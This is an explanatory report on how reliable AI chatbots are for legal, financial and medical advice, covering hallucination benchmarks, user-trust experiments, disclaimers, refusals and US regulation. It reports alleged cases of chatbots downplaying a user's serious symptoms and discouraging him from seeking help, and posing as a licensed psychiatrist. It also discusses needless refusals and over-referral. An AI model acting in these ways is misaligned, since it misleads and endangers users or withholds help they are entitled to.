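The main study of this problem, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025), tested three research tools sold to lawyers: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use RAG, so they search a legal library before answering. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters had advertised that its tools avoided hallucinations.

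The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing the answers:

- 80 were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 turned on a particular place or date, such as whether a rule still applies.
- 22 contained a false assumption about the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a decision.

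Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no sources for its main claims. A grader who had not seen the original marks regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
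| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal library. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI seems safer than it is because it so often gave no usable answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers (17 of 82), compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

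Few of the errors looked like those in *Mata*. Westlaw's tool wrote that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as getting back part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court decided the opposite. In other answers, the tools confused one side's argument with the court's decision. According to one answer, a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

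A citation to a valid case can make a false answer look reliable. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI described a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but that case merely described the old test. A reader who checked that the case existed and was still valid would have found nothing wrong.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the citation that could have alerted them to the problem.

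*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. This is stricter than the grounding checks used for AI Overviews. Unlike a medical leaflet from another country, which may still be useful, a court decision from the wrong state may carry no legal weight.

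The researchers chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, so the percentages don't measure how often lawyers get bad answers in everyday work. The researchers ran the tests in the spring of 2024, and the companies have had more than two years since then to improve their tools. Recent work, including UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), still cites the range of 17% to 33%.

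### Newer tests

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with practising lawyers on 200 US legal questions (Vals AI's *Industry Reports*). An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained no incorrect elements. The lawyers averaged 71%, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the legal products scored from 79% to 81%, according to Xira. About one in five AI answers therefore contained an error, compared with an average of 29% of the lawyers' answers.

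That result helps balance the court cases, which record only failures. It is weaker evidence about the tools that most US lawyers use, because the market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider notes in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations for invented cases. A citation failed if the case didn't exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. The failure rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

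Even a small rate of fake citations adds up over a long document. If a filing has ten citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being fake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. If each has a 1.23% chance, the figure is about 12%. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which are harder to check.

Charlotin's explanation that better models have reduced the number of cases could still be right, although these results seem to contradict it. The latest model tested was from late 2025, while the apparent decline came during 2026. Many people have also moved to tools that search before answering.

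Demir tested how a model responds when the right authority isn't available. Each question showed a passage from a court decision that cited an earlier case, with the description of the earlier case's ruling removed. The model had to pick the missing description from a list or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct description on the list with one from another case.

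Six LLMs chose a wrong ruling on those questions between 38% of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% of the time (GPT-4o-mini, an old model). Demir used small, cheap models on minimal reasoning settings, so the strongest current models might do better. Still, the result fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing, and people may ask chatbots for a case that proves their point when no such case exists.

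Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lookup tool can catch a fake case, and a service that tracks later rulings can catch an overturned one, but only someone who knows the case can catch a needless concession.

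### Whose advice people prefer

Most of this research concerns lawyers, who have the training to check an answer, but *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 members of the UK public. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit legal advice forum. GPT-4o and specialist lawyers each answered all 18.

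In the first experiment, 100 people read nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Half of the people were told who had written each answer.

| | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Author hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Author named | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Author hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know who wrote the advice, they preferred the chatbot's by about half a point, and a second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller preference in the same direction. When they did know, the difference was not significant. Labels seem to have helped the lawyers more than they hurt the chatbot, although the evidence that they changed the preference is weak (p = 0.04).

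In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer. Shown one answer of each kind, a participant would have a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's, compared with 50% for pure guessing. So people could tell the difference slightly better than chance, but not reliably.

The researchers didn't check whether the advice was right, so the experiments can't show that people preferred worse advice. Two of the published examples suggest they may sometimes have done so. In one, the question was about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o treated this as a real law and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something different.

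The other question came from someone whose council had rejected a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o cited several sections of planning law and advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, though there are exceptions such as conservation areas. A reader who followed the chatbot's advice might have paid for a new fence unnecessarily.

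The chatbot's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which isn't how they normally advise clients. As in Li and Aral's experiment, participants didn't have to act on what they read.

People without a lawyer may also get worse answers to begin with. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, which a chatbot may accept and build on. This is plausible, and the traffic ticket is an example. But Magesh and colleagues found that most of the tools they tested handled false assumptions fairly well. People with legal training wrote the test questions, though, and a false assumption may be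 harder to spot in a worried tenant's question.

### Who checks the answer

In a lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look for fake cases, and the judge needs to read the cited authorities before relying on them. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers questioned the fake cases before they could affect the result. A patient who reads in a chatbot's answer that two drugs are safe together has no opponent with a reason to prove the answer wrong.

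Liu and colleagues point out that the check moves work from the person who used the AI to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, who often have little time for it. The check can also miss errors. Demir notes that the documented cases include judges' own orders, where an error may already have affected somebody's rights.

It also covers only what people file in court. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they would be likely to ask an LLM for legal advice, with tenancy among the most popular subjects. A tenant who wrongly learns from a chatbot that the landlord may keep the deposit will probably never sue, so no judge will see the mistake. Legal advice of this kind is as hard to monitor as medical advice. The 2,334 decisions therefore show much about bad citations in court but very little about how often people give up rights they have.

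### Financial advice

There is much less evidence on financial advice. Schneiders and colleagues cite work that found LLMs unreliable at retrieving even basic financial information. But finance has no well-known counterpart to Charlotin's database, and few experiments have measured whether ordinary people follow a chatbot's advice about money.

The most useful consumer test comes from Which?, a British consumer group. In 2025, it put 40 questions to six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Experts scored the answers, and the tools' totals ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. These scores are not error rates for financial advice, because the questions also covered law, health, travel and consumer rights, and the experts marked qualities such as clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy.

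One question was about how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British account in which interest and investment gains are tax-free, and an adult can pay in at most £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't point out the mistake, so a reader might have paid in £5,000 too much.

The cost of that error is easy to estimate. Suppose the whole £25,000 goes into cash ISAs that pay 4% interest. The extra £5,000 earns £200 in a year, and that interest isn't entitled to the tax exemption:

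tax owed = £5,000 × 4% × 40% = £80

This applies to someone who pays 40% tax and has already used up their separate allowance for savings interest. Many basic-rate taxpayers would owe nothing, because they can usually earn £1,000 of interest a year tax-free.

Even the £80 overstates the added harm in most cases, because the same person would have owed the same tax on an ordinary savings account. They lose £80 only if they could have avoided the tax, for example by giving the £5,000 to a spouse with an unused ISA allowance. They may also have to correct the mistake. Although two popular chatbots made this clear factual error, its likely cost is small. A mistake about when to withdraw a pension could cost far more, but the ISA example is not evidence of how often chatbots make such mistakes.

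The best evidence on how people respond comes from *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025), a laboratory study in which 64 people discussed investments with LLM advisers. The LLMs were often about as good as human advisers at finding out what people wanted, but they had trouble when a person's wishes conflicted. Participants were poor judges of the advice. They were more satisfied with an adviser that had an outgoing personality, although it gave worse recommendations. This resembles the preference for the chatbot's legal advice, but the study is weak evidence about savers in general because it was small and participants weren't risking their own money.

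Regulators have warned the public without waiting for better evidence. In January 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the brokerage regulator FINRA and an association of state regulators issued a joint alert. It was mainly about fraudsters who use AI as a selling point, but it also told investors not to rely only on AI-generated information. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warned in 2025 that public AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice and may use outdated or wrong information. In response to the test by Which?, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that people who follow a general chatbot's advice can't turn to the financial ombudsman or the national compensation scheme, as they could with an authorised firm. In these warnings, regulators described possible harms but didn't estimate how many people have lost money.

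The lack of an ombudsman also helps explain why the evidence is thin. Complaints against authorised advisers leave a record, but a saver who loses money on a chatbot's suggestion may have nobody to complain to. Bad financial advice is also harder to recognise than a fake court case, because a fund's rise or fall does not reliably show whether the advice was good, and the effects of saving too little for retirement may take 30 years to appear.

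Tax is a partial exception because the tax authority has a reason to check. ISA providers report what people pay in, so the authority can discover that someone has paid in too much. Like patients, savers usually have no such check on their choices about investments, pensions and insurance. An insurer may examine a policy closely only after a claim, when it is too late to buy the right cover.

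## Tests of warnings, uncertainty labels and source checks

Patients and savers lack the outside check that a court provides, so developers and researchers have tried to build safeguards into AI products. A safeguard works if people accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones. Many tests measure something easier, such as how often a warning appears or how much people trust answers overall.

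### How often chatbots give disclaimers

The simplest safeguard is a sentence saying that the chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 health questions, three times each, and checked the answers for such a sentence. The average share of answers that included one fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

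Most of the drop in disclaimers probably came earlier than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer 57.2% of the time, which accounts for 6.4 (57.2 / 9) of the 7.5 percentage points in that year's average. The other eight averaged little more than 1%. Over the whole period, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

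In O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may have dropped disclaimers to win trust and users. This is a guess about motives, since outsiders can't see why a model's behaviour changed.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) did, and found it in 97% of 908 answers to people who had described undiagnosed symptoms. Both studies included Grok 3. None of its answers in the test by Sharma and colleagues contained a disclaimer, but 89% of its answers to Reis's questions plainly advised seeing a doctor. These results are compatible because a chatbot can advise someone to see a doctor without saying that it is not a doctor itself.

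Results for medical images are harder to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on mammograms, X-rays and skin photographs had almost disappeared by late 2024. But in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. The studies used different prompts and images, and nobody has tested which difference mattered. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of newer models on back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images. The 28% figure is rough because each model answered only five image questions.

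### Whether disclaimers change behaviour

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the answers had a disclaimer. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% across those seven, and the highest share was about the same for answers without a disclaimer.

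Among the answers with a disclaimer, participants most often wanted a second opinion on one that advised ignoring heartburn because it is never dangerous. Three quarters of participants thought this advice was inaccurate, so the advice itself, rather than the disclaimer, may have prompted this. The researchers did not show the same answer with and without a disclaimer, and the disclaimers varied in wording, so the survey can't separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of the advice.

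*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) varied the placement of disclaimers on short texts about medicine, finance and AI. The 52 participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small print at the end, 3.40 for bold print at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and the differences were not significant. But the average was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer to influence anyone, so these ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. The paper's claim that disclaimers can create overconfidence rests mainly on comments from participants who took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

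Spoken warnings may work better. Reis cites an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, and other work in which disclaimers had little effect.

Readers also learn little from a disclaimer that appears on good and bad answers alike. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the cases where DeepSeek R1 gave the most disclaimers were not noticeably those where it gave the most potentially harmful answers. Someone with sudden eye pain could not have reliably used the disclaimers to tell which answers were risky.

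### General doubt and useful doubt

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 720 | 60 |
| The same warning on every answer | 540 | 40 |
| A label mostly on wrong answers | 702 | 30 |

The general warning prevents 20 mistakes but leads people to reject 180 right answers they would otherwise have accepted. The targeted label prevents 30 mistakes and leads people to reject only 18 right answers.

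Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance on good and bad advice separately, which Li and Aral's test of highlighting did not do. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a warning to verify it, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some as hints without a direct answer.

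These designs reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally also reduced reliance on good advice. Only the warning improved people's choices about when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions. That is a better result for disclaimers than the surveys suggest. However, the researchers chose tasks that people could reason through but couldn't easily look up. A warning to think again may help with a logic puzzle, but thinking harder won't reveal a drug interaction that someone has never heard of.

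Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice doesn't reliably help them judge it. In the four experiments in *Interacting with fallible AI*, some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. Overall, the instruction did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′. One experiment showed a benefit, and the other three showed no effect or a slight tendency to do worse.

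### When a chatbot says it is unsure

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own words. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a workshop at the CIKM computing conference in 2025. Six people decided whether to adopt answers to trivia questions. Half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure", and half had a citation clearly unrelated to the answer.

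| | Adopted without stated uncertainty | Adopted with stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Citation matched | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Citation did not match | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that stated uncertainty reduced adoption when the citation didn't match and had little effect when it did. Each percentage covers 60 decisions, so adoption fell by six answers in the first case and four in the second. A difference of two answers among six people is no evidence that the effect of stated uncertainty depended on whether the citation matched.

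The effect on checking was much larger. People opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of the others. This would matter if it held up in a larger study, because people rarely open sources on their own. But participants who know a study is about answers and sources may check more than they would at home.

Some of the published figures may be wrong. Together, they imply that when people did not open the source, they adopted nearly all of the answers with a mismatched citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though they should not have been able to tell the difference without looking. The study also attached the phrase to both right and wrong answers, so it didn't test whether a model can express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

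Readers may not notice cautious wording, such as a "probably" in the middle of a fluent paragraph. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people rated how confident the answers sounded. For accurate answers, the published scores average 5.39 out of 7 when the wording was confident and 5.33 when it was tentative.

### Explanations

Some chatbots show an explanation beside the answer, which may be a reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) or an argument a model writes afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people spot mistakes.

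Each of five designs had about 25 participants, and everyone received eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus each time they judged an answer correctly. The last column is calculated here from the other two.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
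| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw reasoning traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results, from the paper's table, don't support the abstract's claim that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the abstract better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones, though by less than 4 points for wrong answers.

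Arguments for and against were the best design for avoiding wrong answers, which would matter most when a mistake is dangerous. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of the explanations are better evidence that explanations can mislead. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were correct 66.7% of the time.

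*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. This is more encouraging than Li and Aral's finding that references raised trust even in a wrong answer about inflation. However, the studies used different measures, and people may use sources more carefully when answering a factual question than when rating an essay on policy.

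### Checking each claim against its source

Developers can build the audits' claim-by-claim method into the product by linking each claim to the exact sentence that supports it. A reader who asks about ibuprofen and Tarvolin can then click through to the relevant line of the leaflet instead of its first page. This makes checking faster but doesn't help people who never click the links.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* describes three ways to produce such links from hospital notes. A model can write the answer and citations together, write the answer first and add citations later, or write only from sentences already chosen for it. Adding citations later risks the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues found. Writing from chosen sentences should reduce that risk, but the model may still add something from memory, and the chosen sentences may leave out the important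 one.

Developers can also restrict the search to vetted sources, such as medical guidelines. This keeps out pages such as a supplement seller's blog, but the model can still misstate the guidelines. The legal research tools tested by Magesh and colleagues searched professional libraries and still hallucinated. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes adding a program that checks every fact in a finished medical answer against guidelines and corrects the ones that fail.

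Correction can mean finding a better source, rewriting the claim to match its source, or deleting the claim. SourceCheckup, a program built by Wu and colleagues, shows that software can detect mismatches between claims and sources on a large scale. A preprint on research papers written by AI also tested repair. According to a review on PREreview, checking and repairing the best system's citations raised its citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. That score measures the integrity of references, and nobody tested whether the papers' conclusions became more accurate.

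### False alarms

A checker's mistakes matter more when most claims are sound. Suppose that 11% of claims are unsupported, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, and that a checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

- 110 are unsupported, and the checker flags 110 × 0.8 = 88 of them.
- 890 are sound, and the checker flags 890 × 0.1 = 89 of them.

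Of the 177 flags, 89, or about half, are on sound claims. If the system deletes everything flagged, it loses those 89 sound claims, but the unsupported share falls from 11% to 2.7% (22 of the remaining 823 claims).

With the same checker and the 43% rate from the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 344 of 401 flags (86%) would be right. A product's flags therefore become less reliable as its answers improve, even if the checker stays the same.

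Real checkers can do worse than the hypothetical one. In the hand check of HallOumi, the classifier rejected 30 of 33 unsupported statements but also 16 of 67 supported ones. If those rates held in a set where 11% of claims were unsupported, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong, and deleting every flagged claim would remove about 213 supported claims for every 100 unsupported ones.

In medicine, a deleted claim could be a warning to go to hospital. Automatic deletion could so add to the omissions that already weaken medical answers, even as the citation score improves. A system could avoid some of this by looking for another source before it deletes anything. It could also show the flag to the reader, but readers who find that half the flags are wrong may start to ignore them.

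### Refusal and referral

A chatbot can also decline to answer, or answer and recommend a professional. If a model would be wrong on 20% of a certain kind of question, refusing 100 of them prevents 20 wrong answers but also withholds 80 right ones. Refusing is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm, on average, as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of drug doses for infants, but probably isn't true of the ovulation question that Claude declined to answer.

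What the person does next matters as well. A refusal may send one person to a pharmacist and another to a worse website.

Companies may not apply refusals consistently. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, refusals to recommend remedies clustered by date and by chatbot rather than by type of complaint, and the researchers could often get around them. The researchers suspect software changes caused this pattern. Although homeopathy is an unusual subject, refusals that vary by date are hard to justify as medical caution.

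The hints in Bo and colleagues' experiment were a milder way of withholding an answer. They led people to rely on their own judgment more appropriately, but also made them take significantly longer. This tradeoff may suit a student better than a parent with a sick child.

Advising people to see a doctor keeps the information in an answer and adds a route to help, but Reis's study shows that this advice can mean little when nearly everyone gets it. A doctor and a psychologist judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the 227 people who asked questions. Based on the published counts, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 each referred at least 66% of those 77 to a doctor anyway. Unnecessary visits cost money and take up appointments. Reis also cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were especially likely to use chatbots for health advice. Some of them may be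 asking a chatbot because they can't see a doctor.

At the other extreme, 40 people described symptoms that called for timely or urgent care in person. GPT-4o gave urgent advice in only 23 answers, two of them to people with minor problems, so at least 19 of the 40 got no urgent advice. Nearly all of them were advised to see a doctor, but someone with a serious illness also needs to know how soon to go. The exact number who got no urgent advice is uncertain because GPT-4o also sorted the answers into categories, and it agreed only moderately with doctors.

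Other tests show chatbots failing to refer people when they should. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 40 answers from each of four chatbots with expert opinion. Reviewers found safety problems in 6 of ChatGPT's answers, 8 of Claude's, 17 of Copilot's and 25 of Gemini's. In 2, 5, 16 and 15 of these, respectively, the problem was too little referral for an examination. Telling everyone to see a professional would fix those answers, but it would also add to the unnecessary visits.

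### When the source itself is wrong

Even a perfect source check only compares an answer with the cited page. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a retracted medical paper. The research tool Consensus returned the paper with an accurate link and no warning. When the librarians asked another tool, SciSpace, whether the paper had been retracted, it answered that the paper did not discuss a retraction. A claim copied word for word from the retracted paper could pass every grounding check.

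Better grounding therefore does not necessarily make advice more accurate, and Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the two in their audit. Retractions are easy to check because a program can look them up in a database. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that judging whether a source is adequate also requires considering its methods, its date and the patients it covers. A dose that a current guideline fully supports can still be dangerous for a reader whose kidneys clear the drug too slowly, if the chatbot never asked about kidney function.

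## The case for and against legal duties on high-stakes answers

Developers were mostly free to drop the reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor, and by 2025 it had almost disappeared from health answers. Human advisers can't drop their obligations so easily. A doctor who stops warning patients about a drug's side effects risks a lawsuit and, if the failure is serious enough, losing their licence.

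### What binds a human adviser

In the United States, several protections come with professional advice:

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Investment adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to practise | Medical licence | Admission to the bar | Registration with a regulator |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, confidentiality | Reasonable care, loyalty, confidentiality | Care and loyalty to the client |
| Insurance | Some states and many hospitals require it | Optional in most states | Usually optional |
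| Who can end a career | Medical board | Court or bar | Regulator |

British rules are broadly similar, but doctors and solicitors there must have insurance or equivalent cover.

None of these professionals has a duty to be right. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and that this caused them harm, so a wrong diagnosis isn't malpractice if it was reasonable.

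The duty also depends on a relationship with a particular person, which publishers usually don't have with their readers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A chatbot is like the book in that millions of people use the same product, but it also answers one person's question using details that person has typed in, as a doctor would.

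### Which duties reach a chatbot's maker

A professional who uses a chatbot at work remains responsible for the result, and courts have fined lawyers over cases that chatbots invented. But when people ask a general chatbot directly, its maker has no professional licence to lose, needs no malpractice insurance and owes them no professional duty of loyalty.

Pennsylvania is testing whether licensing law applies to chatbot companies. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, so it can ask for a court order without proving that anyone was injured.

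Ordinary negligence law applies to companies of every kind. eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit against OpenAI over a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs. ChatGPT allegedly advised the user at first to see a physician, but later stopped, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help. If that is true, the initial disclaimer did little to protect him.

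OpenAI might invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects websites from many lawsuits over what other people post. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots, but it named no case. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by a lawyer writing as theinnovationattorney, treats the question as undecided. The defence looks weak when a model composed the harmful sentence itself, but it may be stronger when an AI Overview closely repeats someone else's page.

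### What company policies require

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Customers may not build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has an appropriate role. They also may not claim that the AI has professional credentials, or use it to automate high-stakes medical, legal or financial actions without human review.

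The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* says users could still ask ChatGPT for medical, legal and financial advice, although the rule sounded broader, and describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule concerns tools for other people.

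Anthropic's *Usage Policy* exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works, from its rules for high-risk recommendations. High-risk recommendations include interpreting a particular person's symptoms and advising someone on their own taxes or legal rights. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must know that AI helped produce it.

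Both policies regulate what customers do with the models, so in practice a clinic that builds a symptom checker faces a stricter condition than the companies' own chatbots do. Someone who describes chest pain to ChatGPT or Claude at home gets an answer that no qualified person has reviewed. The companies can cut off customers who break the rules, but they can also rewrite the rules, and an injured patient probably can't enforce them.

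### State laws and bills

Most state laws so far govern who a chatbot claims to be. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI products from using words that imply that health advice comes from a licensed human. It applies to developers and to companies that use their models, and each forbidden phrase counts as a separate violation. A chatbot can recommend the wrong dose without breaking this law, as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor or nurse.

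Several states have gone further on mental health. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* traces this to laws Illinois and Nevada passed in 2025. The dates below come from Manatt Health, Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* and Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025).

| State | Rule | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI may not imply that a licensed human is giving health advice | 1 January 2026 |
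| Tennessee | AI may not present itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | Chatbots may not present themselves as mental health providers | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia and Idaho | Same as Colorado | 1 July 2027 |

A New York bill would cover much more than impersonation. People could sue for actual damages if a chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" (quoted by the law firm Dechert) that only a licensed professional may give. Telling users that they are talking to AI would not protect the company. The bill covers businesses that own, operate or deploy a chatbot but not developers that only license the technology, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. OpenAI could therefore be liable for ChatGPT's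 answers but not for those of a law firm's chatbot built on an OpenAI model.

The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) supports action against chatbots that invent a bar number but objects that New York's proposed ban would leave courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. This is a serious problem for questions like whether a landlord may keep a deposit, which a leaflet can answer in general terms, although a useful answer depends on the tenant's lease.

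New York's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) reached its third reading on 4 March 2026 but has not become law, and the State Senate's page lists it in the Rules Committee. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools in 2026, none of which had passed by late July. One would have made chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had acted reasonably. Another would stop developers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overruled the AI.

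### Medical devices, products and investments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. General health information falls outside that definition. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided the clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation themselves. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

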